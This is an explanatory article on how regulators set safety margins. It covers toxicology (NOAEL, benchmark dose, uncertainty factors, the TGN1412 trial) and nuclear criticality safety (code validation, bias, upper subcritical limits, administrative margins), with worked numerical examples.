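A long-term study typically has about 50 animals in each group. One group, the control, gets none of the substance, and each of the others gets a different dose. Researchers include high doses because a study of this size can't detect rare effects. According to EPA, most long-term studies can't detect an effect that occurs in fewer than about 10% of the animals, even when it hardly ever occurs in untreated animals.

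If a study compares 50 dosed animals with 50 controls and no control has the effect, at least 5 dosed animals must have it for the result to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5% level). A dose that harms 10% of animals on average will meet that threshold only 57% of the time.

### Why a weaker study gives a higher "safe" dose

Toxicologists traditionally start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the study found no evidence of harm. In practice, this usually means no statistically significant difference from the control group. The next dose up, where harm did appear, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL).

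Suppose two laboratories test the same chemical at 3, 10 and 30 mg/kg/day, one with 50 animals per group and the other with 10. The same proportions fall ill in both studies: none of the controls, none at 3 mg/kg/day, 20% at 10 and 50% at 30. In the large study, 10 sick animals out of 50 at the middle dose is statistically significant, so the NOAEL is 3 mg/kg/day. In the small study, 2 out of 10 at that dose is not significant (*p* = 0.24), so the NOAEL is 10 mg/kg/day.

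The smaller study produced a "safe" dose more than three times higher, even though a fifth of its animals fell ill at that dose. With the same kind of 95% upper bound used for clean records, the true proportion could be as high as 51%.

Effects of this size can go undetected at real NOAELs. EFSA's 2017 guidance on the *use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* calculated upper bounds on the undetected effect for a small set of substances. The bounds ran from about 3% to 30% for effects that an animal either has or doesn't have. EFSA's current *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimated effect at the NOAEL, averaged over many studies, is close to 10%.

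A company that wants a high permitted dose therefore benefits from a weak study, just as a polluting factory benefits from a laboratory with insensitive tests. International test guidelines reduce the problem by recommending group sizes and dose spacing, but they can't remove the incentive, because it comes from the definition of the NOAEL.

### The benchmark dose

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed a different starting point, the benchmark dose. Toxicologists first choose a small but measurable effect, called the benchmark response. For yes-or-no effects this is usually 10% extra risk, meaning 10% of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy fall ill. They then fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups, read off the dose that produces this effect, and calculate a 95% lower confidence bound on it. This bound, called the BMDL, becomes the starting dose.

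One of the simplest curves gives the share of animals that fall ill at dose *x* as

1 − e^(−*bx*),

where *b* measures how potent the chemical is. The value of *b* that best fits both imaginary studies is 0.0208. The dose at which 10% fall ill is then −ln(0.9)/*b*, or 5.1 mg/kg/day. For the lower bound, one asks how potent the chemical could be before the results became too improbable. With 50 animals per group, *b* could be as high as 0.0272. With 10 per group, the data rule out less, and *b* could be as high as 0.0368.

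| | 50 animals per group | 10 animals per group |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL (mg/kg/day) | 3 | 10 |
| Benchmark dose for 10% extra risk | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Lower bound (BMDL) | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Limit for people from the NOAEL, divided by 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Limit for people from the BMDL, divided by 100 | 0.039 | 0.029 |

The smaller study now gives the lower limit, so a company that wants a higher one has a reason to pay for more animals.

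Relying on a single curve is risky because several may fit the same data and give different benchmark doses. More and colleagues recommend fitting a standard set of curves and averaging them, with more weight on those that the data support better. Their method is Bayesian, so the lower bound comes from a probability distribution for the benchmark dose.

Using a benchmark dose still requires some judgement. Toxicologists have no agreed way to choose the benchmark response for effects measured on a scale, such as organ weight. *Selection of the critical effect size alters hazard characterization*, a study of limits for the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, describes a common default of a 5% change, while EPA asks for results based on one standard deviation of the control group. Very poor data can also push the lower bound so low that it is hardly usable. A BMDL for a 10% effect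 is not a harmless dose, and EPA's reviewers could not agree on whether such a starting dose needed an additional factor.

EFSA has preferred the benchmark dose since 2009, but its 2026 *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* notes that pesticide assessors still mostly use the NOAEL, which an EU regulation requires.

### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the hundredfold margin, proposing that people get no more than a hundredth of the dose that had no effect in animals. When asked in FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980) how they had picked the number, Fitzhugh said that they had compared doses known to be toxic in people with doses that were safe in animals, and that the figure "just developed over the years".

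His colleague Bert Vos remembered 100 as so extravagant that nobody could be wrong by more. Another colleague, Geoffrey Woodard, recalled a list of some 300 chemicals on which people and animals differed about tenfold on average. He said the group multiplied this by another "nice round number of 10" for safety. Woodard also suggested that they "maybe got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it.

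The justification for the factor of 100 has changed since. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013), an international committee on food additives adopted the factor in 1957 to cover differences between species, illness in the human population, errors in estimating what people eat, and additives that make each other more harmful. By the early 1980s toxicologists were reading the same 100 as 10 for the difference between animals and people, times 10 for differences among people, which left nothing to cover mixtures of chemicals.

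In 1993 the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each of the two tenfold safety factors, one for differences between species and one for differences among people, into two parts. One part covers toxicokinetics, which is how much of a chemical reaches the vulnerable tissue and how long it stays there. The other covers toxicodynamics, which is how strongly the tissue reacts. For both factors, Renwick proposed 4 for toxicokinetics and 2.5 for toxicodynamics. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme kept that split for species but divided the human factor into two equal parts of 3.16.

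This division lets toxicologists replace part of the default with data. If measurements show that people end up with 1.5 times as much of a chemical in the blood as rats on the same dose, the 4 becomes 1.5, and the total falls from 100 to 1.5 × 2.5 × 10, or about 38.

These numbers rested on little evidence. For human toxicokinetics, Renwick had data on six drugs and an artificial sweetener in healthy adults. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was no more than 80% of the average. In a bell curve that wide, the top 1% of people have at least 2.9 times the average, which he raised to 4 because the studies were small. He described the defaults as adequate rather than worst-case, and chose them to multiply to 100 so that adopting them "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the factor limits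 added risk to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the protection they say people expect of it.

After another review, EFSA nevertheless kept 100 as its default factor in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, October 2026), but asked for an international group to re-examine the factor's basis. EFSA did not want to change the number unilaterally because regulators all over the world use it.

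### Extra factors, and a worked example

EPA recognises three more sources of uncertainty: a study too short to represent a lifetime, a study in which even the lowest dose caused harm, and a missing type of study. Each can add a factor of up to 10. Where 10 seems too large, EPA uses its square root, 3.16, which it writes as 3. Two such factors multiplied together count as 10, not 9.

Five full factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000. EPA's reviewers thought a chemical with that much uncertainty probably had too little data to set any limit. They recommended capping the product at 3,000 and setting no limit when four or more areas each need the full 10. The cap prevents regulators from using ever larger factors to make up for missing studies.

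EFSA uses smaller factors for some of the same gaps. It divides by 2 to get from a reliable 90-day study to a lifetime one, because comparisons of the two typically found NOAELs that differed by a factor between 1 and 2.6. When a study has only a LOAEL, EPA divides by 10 by default, but Bennekou and colleagues recommend dividing by the ratio between the study's adjacent doses. If each dose was three times the one below it and the lowest caused harm, the factor is 3. They reason that the ratio of LOAEL to NOAEL mostly reflects how the experimenters spaced the doses, rather than a property of the chemical.

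Suppose a chemical has a BMDL of 5 mg/kg/day in rats, and nobody has studied its effects on reproduction over two generations, a gap for which EPA often uses a factor of 3. The limit is

5 / (10 × 10 × 3) = 0.017 mg/kg/day.

Finally, assessors compare this limit with people's exposure. If a daily portion of some food contains 0.5 milligrams of the chemical, a 70-kilogram adult who eats it takes in 0.007 mg/kg/day, less than half the limit. A 12-kilogram toddler who eats the same portion takes in 0.042 mg/kg/day, two and a half times the limit, so whether the chemical passes depends on whose exposure the assessor checks.

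Some assessments skip the limit and divide the starting dose directly by the exposure. The result is called the "margin of exposure". Here it is 700 for the adult and 120 for the toddler, and the safety factors require at least 300.

*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* points out that only two of EPA's five uncertainty factors, the one for human variation and the one for a missing NOAEL, move to a lower risk on the same dose-response curve. The other three estimate where a different curve lies, such as the one for people instead of rats. This assumes that the second curve resembles the first.

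### Replacing fixed factors with probabilities

A limit of 0.017 mg/kg/day does not show how many people it protects, or with what confidence. WHO's *Guidance document on evaluating and expressing uncertainty in hazard characterization* (2017) gives a method for estimating both. As Chiu (2020) explains, the assessor first defines a target dose, at which a stated share of the population would show an effect of a stated size. The assessor then expresses each uncertainty factor as a probability distribution with a median and a spread, and calculates a confidence interval for the target dose.

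*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* estimates the concentration of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, that affects the nervous system in the most sensitive 1% of people. It starts from a concentration in air of 3.6 parts per million (ppm), which comes from a study of people, so it needs no factor for differences between species. Dividing by a median factor of 9.7 gives 0.37 ppm.

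Both numbers are uncertain. The 95th percentile is 1.89 times the median for the starting point and 4.3 times the median for human variation. Because independent errors seldom both reach their extremes, the method squares the logarithms of these two ratios, adds them, takes the square root and converts the result back from a logarithm. This gives a combined factor of about 4.9, compared with 8.1 from multiplying the ratios. Dividing 0.37 ppm by 4.9 gives a 95% lower bound of 0.08 ppm. For the most sensitive 0.1% of people, the median factor rises to 20 and the lower bound drops to 0.02 ppm.

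In this example, the traditional tenfold factor for human variation is about right as a best estimate of what protects 99% of people. It leaves no margin for error in that estimate, and it is too small to protect 99.9%.

EPA's own limit for the solvent, set with fixed factors, is 0.0059 ppm. At that level, the paper puts the risk of the nervous-system effect at between 0.3 and 1.5 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The cancer risk at the same concentration is 1 in 100,000. A limit set with fixed factors may therefore be far less protective than people assume. However, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution in the most sensitive thousandth of the population, where there are hardly any data. Bennekou and colleagues recommend that EFSA look into probabilistic methods but do not yet adopt them.

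### What it costs to look for a 1% effect

Toxicologists rely on safety factors and dose-response curves because direct tests for small effects need large numbers of animals. Suppose a laboratory wants a 95% chance of detecting that a dose gives tumours to an extra 1% of mice. If untreated mice never get that tumour, the laboratory needs about 900 mice in each group. If 1% of untreated mice get it, the laboratory needs about 3,200 per group, and if 10% do, about 20,000.

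In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research gave about 24,000 female mice various doses of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a known carcinogen. The study was called ED01, after the "effective dose" for 1% of animals. Liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose. Bladder tumours hardly increased at low doses but rose steeply at higher ones.

One of the largest animal experiments ever run measured effects as small as about 1% and found two differently shaped dose-response curves for one chemical in one strain of mouse. A laboratory would need more than 900,000 mice per group to detect a risk of 1 in 100,000 directly, even for a tumour that never occurs naturally.

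### The dispute over thresholds

Toxicologists have to assume the shape of the dose-response curve below the range that experiments can reach. Suppose that 5 mg/kg/day of some chemical gives tumours to 10% of animals, and that people take in a hundredth of that dose. At least three curves could fit the same animal data. If risk is proportional to dose, 1 person in 1,000 will get a tumour. If it rises with the square of the dose, 1 in 100,000 will. If there is a threshold above the dose people get, nobody will.

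For most kinds of harm, toxicologists assume a threshold dose below which a chemical has no ill effect, because the body can break down a small dose or repair the damage. For carcinogens that damage DNA, many assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, all the way to zero, because even a single molecule might alter a gene, and lowering the dose only makes this less likely. Defenders of thresholds reply that cells also repair DNA, and that some chemicals cause tumours only indirectly, such as by injuring tissue at high doses.

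A small extra dose could still harm someone in a large population if each person has a threshold below which a chemical does no harm. Thresholds differ between people, and someone who is already ill or exposed to similar chemicals may be close to theirs. Martin and colleagues add that even if doses with no effect exist, nobody can measure where they are.

The limit depends heavily on whether toxicologists assume a threshold. *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A* argues that this flame retardant causes cancer without altering DNA, and that it has a threshold. It divides a BMDL of 25.6 mg/kg/day for a 10% effect by 100, which gives a limit of 0.26 mg/kg/day. If risk instead fell in a straight line with dose, limiting it to 1 in 100,000 would mean dividing the same BMDL by 10,000, which gives 0.0026 mg/kg/day, a hundred times lower. No feasible animal study could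 show which assumption is right, so evidence about how the chemical causes tumours is more useful here than extra animals.

For carcinogens that damage DNA, EFSA reports a margin of exposure instead of extrapolating in a straight line to low doses. The margin is the ratio of the BMDL for a 10% effect to people's exposure, and EFSA treats a margin of 10,000 or more as a low concern. In practice the two methods give similar results, because a straight line would put the risk at a margin of 10,000 at 1 in 100,000.

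### The TGN1412 trial

All the factors so far are based on the assumption that people respond to a chemical as animals do, only at a different dose. A drug trial in London in March 2006 showed what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. It acted on T cells, which direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one from a fragment of a foreign substance and one through a receptor on its surface called CD28. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that TGN1412 attached to CD28 and could activate T cells without the other signal.

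The company tested the antibody on monkeys, whose CD28 it also bound. According to *TGN1412*, a history of the drug, monkeys given 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks came to no harm, so this dose became the NOAEL. Adjusting for body size gave an equivalent human dose of about 16 mg/kg, and dividing by the customary safety factor of 10 gave 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose a first dose of 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' NOAEL, which was cautious by the standards of the procedure.

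On 13 March, six healthy young men received the drug, about ten minutes apart, and two others received a placebo. Within 90 minutes, all six had a severe inflammatory reaction. Their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. Within a day, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They survived, but some had permanent injuries.

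Investigators later found an important difference between the species. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers choose human doses, attributes the reaction to CD28, a receptor that people have on their effector memory T cells but the monkeys did not. These are experienced immune cells that can release cytokines quickly. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to different receptors.

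A safety factor could not have corrected for this. Dividing a monkey dose by 10 or 500 allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys to a reaction that occurs in both. The monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg because the dangerous reaction did not occur in them, so their NOAEL gave almost no information about the dose at which it would start in people. If the mechanism differs, a factor will be large enough only by luck, so safety factors are reliable only when the untested case differs from the tested one in degree.

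As with TGN1412, animal tests did not reveal the danger of the antiviral drug fialuridine. It had been tested in several species before a 1993 trial in which it destroyed patients' livers, killing five and leaving two in need of transplants. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the difference to a transporter that carries the drug into the energy-producing parts of cells in humans but not in the test animals.

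After the London trial, the European Medicines Agency changed its guidance for high-risk drugs of this kind. Developers now have to consider the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. They estimate it partly from tests on human cells. One volunteer also receives the drug before the others, so that a severe reaction harms one person instead of six.

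A rough calculation puts the starting dose of TGN1412 that would occupy only 10% of the CD28 receptors at about 0.001 mg/kg, which is 50,000 times below the monkeys' NOAEL. The first volunteers received 0.1 mg/kg. The drug occupies half of the receptors at about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the share occupied at a concentration of *C* nanomoles per litre is *C*/(*C* + 1.9). A dose of 0.1 mg/kg, spread through a man's 2.5 litres of blood plasma, gives about 19 nanomoles per litre, enough to occupy some 90% of the receptors. The volunteers therefore received close to the maximum possible effect.

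The new method still needs a laboratory test that can detect the drug's effect. When researchers mixed the antibody TGN1412 with human blood cells in the ordinary way, the cells released few cytokines. The cells reacted strongly only when the researchers changed the test, for example by fixing the antibody to a surface. A developer who relied on the ordinary test could have concluded that the drug had little effect on human cells.

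## How nuclear criticality engineers allow for known and unknown error

Toxicologists test the chemical they want to certify, though often in animals rather than humans. Engineers who handle uranium and plutonium rarely test their own plant, because the decisive test would be the accident they want to prevent. They certify most plants by computer calculation instead, and test the calculation method by running it on laboratory experiments whose results they already know.

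### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some of these escape the material, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. At *k* = 1 the chain reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the material critical. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. If 1,000 neutrons start a chain, about 77 remain after 50 generations at *k* = 0.95, compared with about 11,500 at *k* = 1.05. In a tank of uranium solution, 50 generations would take a small fraction of a second.

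*k* depends on more than the amount of uranium. A tall, thin column loses more neutrons through its surface than a squat tank holding the same solution. Water mixed with the uranium slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Water around the outside reflects some escaping neutrons back in. Boron and cadmium lower *k* by absorbing neutrons.

US regulations require fuel plant operators to show that every process stays below *k* = 1, with an approved margin, under normal and credible abnormal conditions. Most computer codes that calculate *k* simulate many neutrons and use random draws to decide what happens to each one. The odds come from cross sections, which are measured probabilities that a neutron of a given energy will interact with a given kind of nucleus. In modern codes, errors in these data usually matter more than approximations in the simulation.

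### Testing the calculation against experiments

*Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, a 2025 report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how to test a computer code that calculates *k*, a procedure called validation. Validation relies on critical experiments, in which a laboratory assembles nuclear material until a chain reaction just sustains itself. The true *k* is then about 1, so if the code calculates 0.996, its answer is about 0.004 too low. Critical experiments give a known value to check the code against, as certified reference materials do for a chemical method.

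The application is the tank, store or process that needs a certificate. The analyst first describes its materials, their arrangement and the energies of the neutrons, both in normal operation and after credible mishaps. The analyst next chooses experiments that resemble the application. An international handbook describes thousands of independently reviewed experiments. The analyst then calculates *k* for each chosen experiment, using the same code, data and settings as for the application, and divides the result by the experiment's true *k*, which may differ slightly from 1. The bias is the average of these ratios, minus 1.

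Choosing similar experiments matters because the bias differs from one system to another. Seo, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Standard and Advanced USL Methodologies for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, show why. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the errors in the individual cross sections, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the sensitivity of *k* to each of them in a particular system. For small errors, the size of the resulting error in *k* is approximately

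*e*₁*s*₁ + *e*₂*s*₂ + *e*₃*s*₃ + …

Nobody knows the individual errors in the cross sections. But if an experiment and a storage tank have nearly the same sensitivities to the cross sections, the same errors will produce nearly the same bias in the calculations for both, so the analyst can measure the bias in the experiment and apply it to the tank. The analyst can learn little about the tank from an experiment with very different sensitivities. There are far more cross sections than experiments, so some errors always remain untested.

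Engineers used to judge similarity by experience, comparing features such as enrichment (the share of uranium-235 in the uranium) and the ratio of hydrogen to uranium. Software can now compare the sensitivities and calculate a similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match. Oak Ridge has treated experiments above 0.9 as similar and those between 0.8 and 0.9 as marginal. The index compares the pattern of sensitivities but not their overall size, so, as Seo and colleagues point out, two experiments with the same index can have different biases. It also depends on estimates of how uncertain each cross section is, and physicists keep revising these, so the index for the same experiment and fuel can change. Under one set of estimates, a few experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium fuel scored above 0.8 for a case involving spent reactor fuel. Under a later set, only a French series designed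 to imitate spent fuel did, and under a still later one some others scored above 0.8 again.

### From the bias to an upper subcritical limit

The bias is an average, and the code's error for any one system may be larger. An engineer needs to know how low a value the code might calculate for a tank that is actually critical. To find out, the engineer treats the tank as coming from the same population as the experiments, and estimates a level that the calculated values for nearly all of that population will exceed.

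The calculation accounts for both the variation in results between experiments and the uncertainty in each result, which exists because nobody knows the dimensions and materials of the apparatus perfectly. The analyst squares the standard deviations of the two, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the standard deviations are 0.004 and 0.003, the pooled deviation is 0.005.

The bias uncertainty is the pooled deviation multiplied by a tolerance factor. The usual factor gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the population lies above the resulting level, which engineers call a 95/95 statement. The first 95% allows for the limited sample, and the second for the spread of the systems themselves. The factor is 2.911 for 10 experiments, 2.220 for 30 and 1.927 for 100. As the number of experiments grows, it approaches 1.645, the multiplier in Currie's critical level, because the analyst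 then knows the average and the spread almost exactly.

In 2011 the NRC issued a notice warning that analysts can make this allowance much too small by using the uncertainty of the average result instead of the scatter of the individual results. With 30 experiments, a scatter of 0.0050 corresponds to an uncertainty in the average of only about 0.0009. More experiments shrink that uncertainty further, but the application is a single system, and its bias can differ from the average by as much as any other system's.

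For a negative bias, meaning that the code tends to calculate *k* too low, the formula is:

upper subcritical limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − administrative margin − margin for gaps in validation.

The upper subcritical limit is an acceptance limit for calculated values of *k*. The administrative margin covers errors that nobody has identified or quantified, and the last term covers known shortcomings in the set of experiments. (An AI evaluator could build an acceptance limit from similar terms.)

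The following example is illustrative. An analyst has 30 experiments, a bias of −0.0030 and a pooled deviation of 0.0050.

| Term | Amount | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining chain reaction | | 1.0000 |
| Bias | −0.0030 | 0.9970 |
| Bias uncertainty (2.220 × 0.0050) | −0.0111 | 0.9859 |
| Administrative margin | −0.0500 | 0.9359 |
| Margin for gaps in validation | −0.0050 | 0.9309 |

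The upper subcritical limit is therefore about 0.931. An earlier manual, NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001), requires the calculated *k* plus twice its standard deviation to be below the limit. If the standard deviation from the random draws is 0.001, a tank with a calculated *k* of 0.925 passes because 0.927 is below the limit, and a tank at 0.930 fails because 0.932 is above it.

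The bias and its uncertainty account for only 0.014 of the 0.069 between this limit and 1. The remaining 0.055, or 80%, comes from the two margins, which are based largely on judgement. Extra experiments therefore change the limit very little. With the same bias and scatter, 10 experiments would give a limit of 0.927 and 100 would give 0.932.

### Rules that make the method cautious

A code that tends to calculate *k* too high errs on the safe side. An analyst could use this to justify a higher limit, but NRC generally does not accept that. If the bias in the example were +0.0030, crediting it would give a limit of 0.937, but the standard formula sets it to zero and gives 0.934. NRC's 2025 report explains that overestimating a favourable bias would make the limit unsafe. It adds that underestimating an unfavourable bias is just as dangerous, so the different treatment is hard to justify on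 statistical grounds alone. The rule makes more sense as a precaution against errors that cancel out. A code may calculate *k* too high in the experiments because of two opposite errors, only one of which may be present in the plant.

The tolerance factors in the example assume that the results follow a bell curve. Analysts are supposed to check this, but the usual tests reject a bell curve only on strong evidence. In the 2025 report's simulations of a lopsided distribution, 10% of results fell below a line that only 5% would fall below in a bell curve. The tests detected the problem 9% to 14% of the time with 50 results and 36% to 53% of the time with 250, depending on the test. A small set of experiments is therefore likely to pass, and passing usually lets the analyst use a smaller allowance. The report recommends also plotting the data and looking especially for too many low values.

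If the results do not follow a bell curve, the analyst can use the lowest one as the lower limit on what the code might give for a critical system. By the same algebra as the rule of three, the chance that *n* independent experiments all fall in the top 95% of the population is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. With 59 experiments, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population lies above the lowest result, whatever the shape of the distribution.

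An analyst with fewer experiments has to subtract a penalty. The 2025 report lists penalties by level of confidence, which correspond to these numbers of experiments:

| Experiments | Confidence in the lowest result | Penalty in *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 59 or more | at least 95% | none |
| 45 to 58 | 90% to 95% | none |
| 32 to 44 | 80% to 90% | 0.01 |
| 24 to 31 | 70% to 80% | 0.02 |
| 18 to 23 | 60% to 70% | 0.03 |
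| 14 to 17 | 50% to 60% | 0.04 |
| 10 to 13 | 40% to 50% | 0.05 |
| 9 or fewer | below 40% | more data needed |

Suppose the results of the 30 experiments in the example fail the bell-curve test, and the lowest result is 0.985, with an uncertainty of 0.003. The bias uncertainty is then the sum of the distance from the average down to that result (0.012), the result's own uncertainty (0.003), and the penalty (0.02), which comes to 0.035. The upper subcritical limit drops from 0.931 to 0.907.

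The history of these penalties resembles that of the toxicologists' factor of 100. Two earlier documents list the values without giving their source. The 2025 report describes them as conservative because they are large compared with the biases of modern codes, and notes that smaller penalties are difficult to justify without knowing the basis for these. The table also lists no penalty for sets of 45 to 58 experiments, although these are too few to reach the 95% confidence that the method otherwise requires.

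These calculations assume that the experiments are independent. Laboratories usually run critical experiments in series, with the same fuel rods, tank and instruments, because this is cheaper and shows how *k* responds to one change at a time. If the laboratory has the enrichment of the rods slightly wrong, every result in the series shares the error. Thirty such experiments might provide only as much information as ten independent ones, in which case the tolerance factor should be 2.911 instead of 2.220. The standard methods do not make this correction, which makes the bias uncertainty too small, according to the 2025 report. Engineers have no agreed way to calculate how strongly experiments are correlated. The American standard on validation therefore advises drawing them from several independent series, which reduces the effect of shared errors but does not show how much of it remains.

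Analysts also need a physical reason to drop an experiment, such as an inconsistency in the laboratory's records. They may not drop one merely because it lowers the limit or makes the data fit a normal distribution less well. NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities*, June 2006 guidance for staff who review licence applications, says they should be concerned if an applicant has discarded more than 1% or 2% of the experiments.

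A validation covers only the exact method the analyst tested. A new version of the code always requires a new validation, and most patches do too. After an operating system update, users have to confirm that the code still works the same way. NRC's 2001 guide also warns that an inexperienced user can change the bias by modelling the experiments badly.

### The area of applicability

The area of applicability is the range of systems similar enough to the experiments for the measured bias to hold. Analysts describe it by features such as fuel type, enrichment, the materials that slow or absorb neutrons, and neutron energies. If the bias changes steadily with one of these features, they can fit a line through the results and use it to estimate the bias for the application. NRC guidance suggests extending the line by less than 10% beyond the experiments, and bridging gaps between experiments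 of less than 20% of the range.

Defining the area broadly, so that one validation covers a whole plant, can misstate the bias for particular materials in it. The 2025 report shows this using experiments with highly enriched uranium. The bias was −0.0038 in water solutions and +0.0012 in solid metal. Pooling all the experiments gave −0.0013, which would understate the size of the bias for any tank of solution by 0.0025. The two groups depend on almost entirely different parts of the nuclear data, because neutrons move much faster in metal than in water, which slows them down.

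The report's second example is more worrying. It is a uranium solution made with heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Its average neutron energy lies between those of the ordinary solutions and the metal, so it appears to be inside the tested range. The fitted line predicted a bias of −0.0022, but the true bias was −0.0125. More experiments with ordinary water or metal would not have revealed the error, because neither depends on the data for heavy hydrogen. As with TGN1412, the untested case differed in kind from the tested ones, but the measure used to compare them showed only a difference of degree. The error in *k*, about 0.010, is nearly as large as the whole bias uncertainty in the worked example, but much smaller than the administrative margin of 0.05.

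Sometimes no suitable experiments exist. For example, spent reactor fuel contains fission products, the fragments of split nuclei, and few experiments include them in realistic amounts. Adding a few relevant experiments to a large set does not solve this, because averaging over the set hides any bias they reveal. It is better to leave the untested material out of the model, if doing so raises the calculated *k* and the result still passes. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate how wrong the data might be and subtract a margin. For a panel loaded with boron, the 2025 report changes the boron content by 10% and subtracts the resulting change in *k* from the limit. The published uncertainty in the boron data is at most 2%. The report describes the extra factor of five as arbitrary, chosen because it is easy to defend.

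### The administrative margin

The administrative margin allows for errors that nobody has found, which can't appear in a table of biases, and for errors that people suspect but can't quantify. According to NRC's 2006 guidance, plants had received approval for quite different margins over the years, with almost no guidance on how to choose one. Applicants were also pressing for smaller margins, because a smaller margin raises the limit and lets a plant store and process more material.

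The March draft, NRC's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006), set a floor of 0.02, and the final text kept it in June. NRC gave several reasons for the floor. Physicists generally do not know the cross sections to better than 1% or 2%. Validation studies commonly show biases and scatter of a few hundredths in *k*. Errors discovered in the codes themselves had also changed *k* by 0.01 to 0.02. NRC reported one such error in 2005, in how a widely used code handled geometry.

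The floor is thus an empirical rule, based on the size of unexpected errors found in the past. It can't allow for a type of error larger than any found so far, and NRC concedes that such errors remain possible. The floor applies only "under the best possible conditions". For typical plants that handle low-enriched uranium, NRC generally accepts a margin of 0.05 without a detailed justification if the validation is sound. For highly enriched uranium, where *k* often responds more strongly to small changes, the guidance gives no standard figure.

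An applicant who wants an administrative margin below 0.05 must justify it, for example with experiments nearly identical to the application. Cautious assumptions elsewhere in the calculation are one of the better justifications. Engineers often ignore the neutrons that steel walls absorb, or assume the most dangerous concentration of a solution, and these choices typically raise the calculated *k* by several hundredths. That increase is a hidden margin, and the true distance from criticality is at least the sum of the hidden and administrative margins. The NRC will count the hidden margin only if the operator commits to keeping it for the life of the plant. Faster computers had led engineers to build more realistic models, which removes hidden margin, at the same time as operators were asking to reduce the administrative margin.

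NRC does not accept a purely statistical argument that an administrative margin is large enough. Some applicants had calculated the limit with two statistical formulas, only one of which included the margin. They argued that the margin was large enough if that formula gave the lower limit. NRC replied that this comparison covers only the errors that either formula describes, whereas the margin is mainly for errors that neither describes.

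Seo and colleagues object that administrative margins remove the incentive to understand how the methods differ. They also find the resulting safety margins hard to interpret, and worry about new reactor types, for which there are few relevant experiments. They have a point, since a standard deduction of 0.05 takes no account of how well an analyst understands the bias. But better statistics would not have revealed a programming error that the chosen experiments did not trigger. For new reactors, the shortage of experiments seems a reason to keep a large margin until somebody runs more.

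Whisper, a method from Los Alamos National Laboratory, partly meets the objection by dividing the administrative margin into parts, which makes it easier to see what each is for. It calculates one part from the remaining uncertainty in the nuclear data, sets aside 0.005 for undetected software errors, and leaves the rest to the analyst. However, 0.005 is smaller than the code errors that the NRC cited in 2006, so the analyst's part still has to cover a lot.

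### A low *k* can still be unsafe

The margins so far are all differences in *k*. NRC's 2006 guidance calls the difference between a system's actual *k* and the critical value its margin of subcriticality. The margin of safety measures how far the system is from critical in physical terms, such as how much more uranium or water would make it critical.

A vessel of dry uranium dioxide powder can have a *k* far below 1, so a calculation of the dry vessel would easily pass, but the vessel may become critical if water gets in. Natural uranium in ordinary water can have a *k* close to 1 but can never exceed 1. The powder is therefore more dangerous even though its *k* is lower. A larger administrative margin would not help with the powder, because the calculation for the dry vessel is correct. The engineer has to calculate the flooded vessel as well, or make flooding very unlikely.

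A margin in *k* also can't make up for a poor description of the plant. At a fuel factory in Novosibirsk, Russia, two flat vessels were designed to be 100 millimetres thick, thin enough to let many neutrons escape. Over the years the vessels bulged to as much as 132 millimetres in places, and a crust containing uranium built up inside. The factory also switched from 36% enriched uranium, which it had approval to use, to 90% enriched uranium without consulting the regulator. In May 1997 the vessels became critical with less than 20 kilograms of uranium-235, although design calculations had suggested that this would take at least 100 kilograms. Nobody received a significant radiation dose.

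### The double contingency principle

Engineers deal with mishaps through the double contingency principle, which is part of the American standard for criticality safety. A process should be designed so that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent changes at the same time. For the dry powder, one safeguard might be a sealed lid and the other a room without water pipes. Neither a lid left open nor a leaking roof would then be enough alone to cause an accident.

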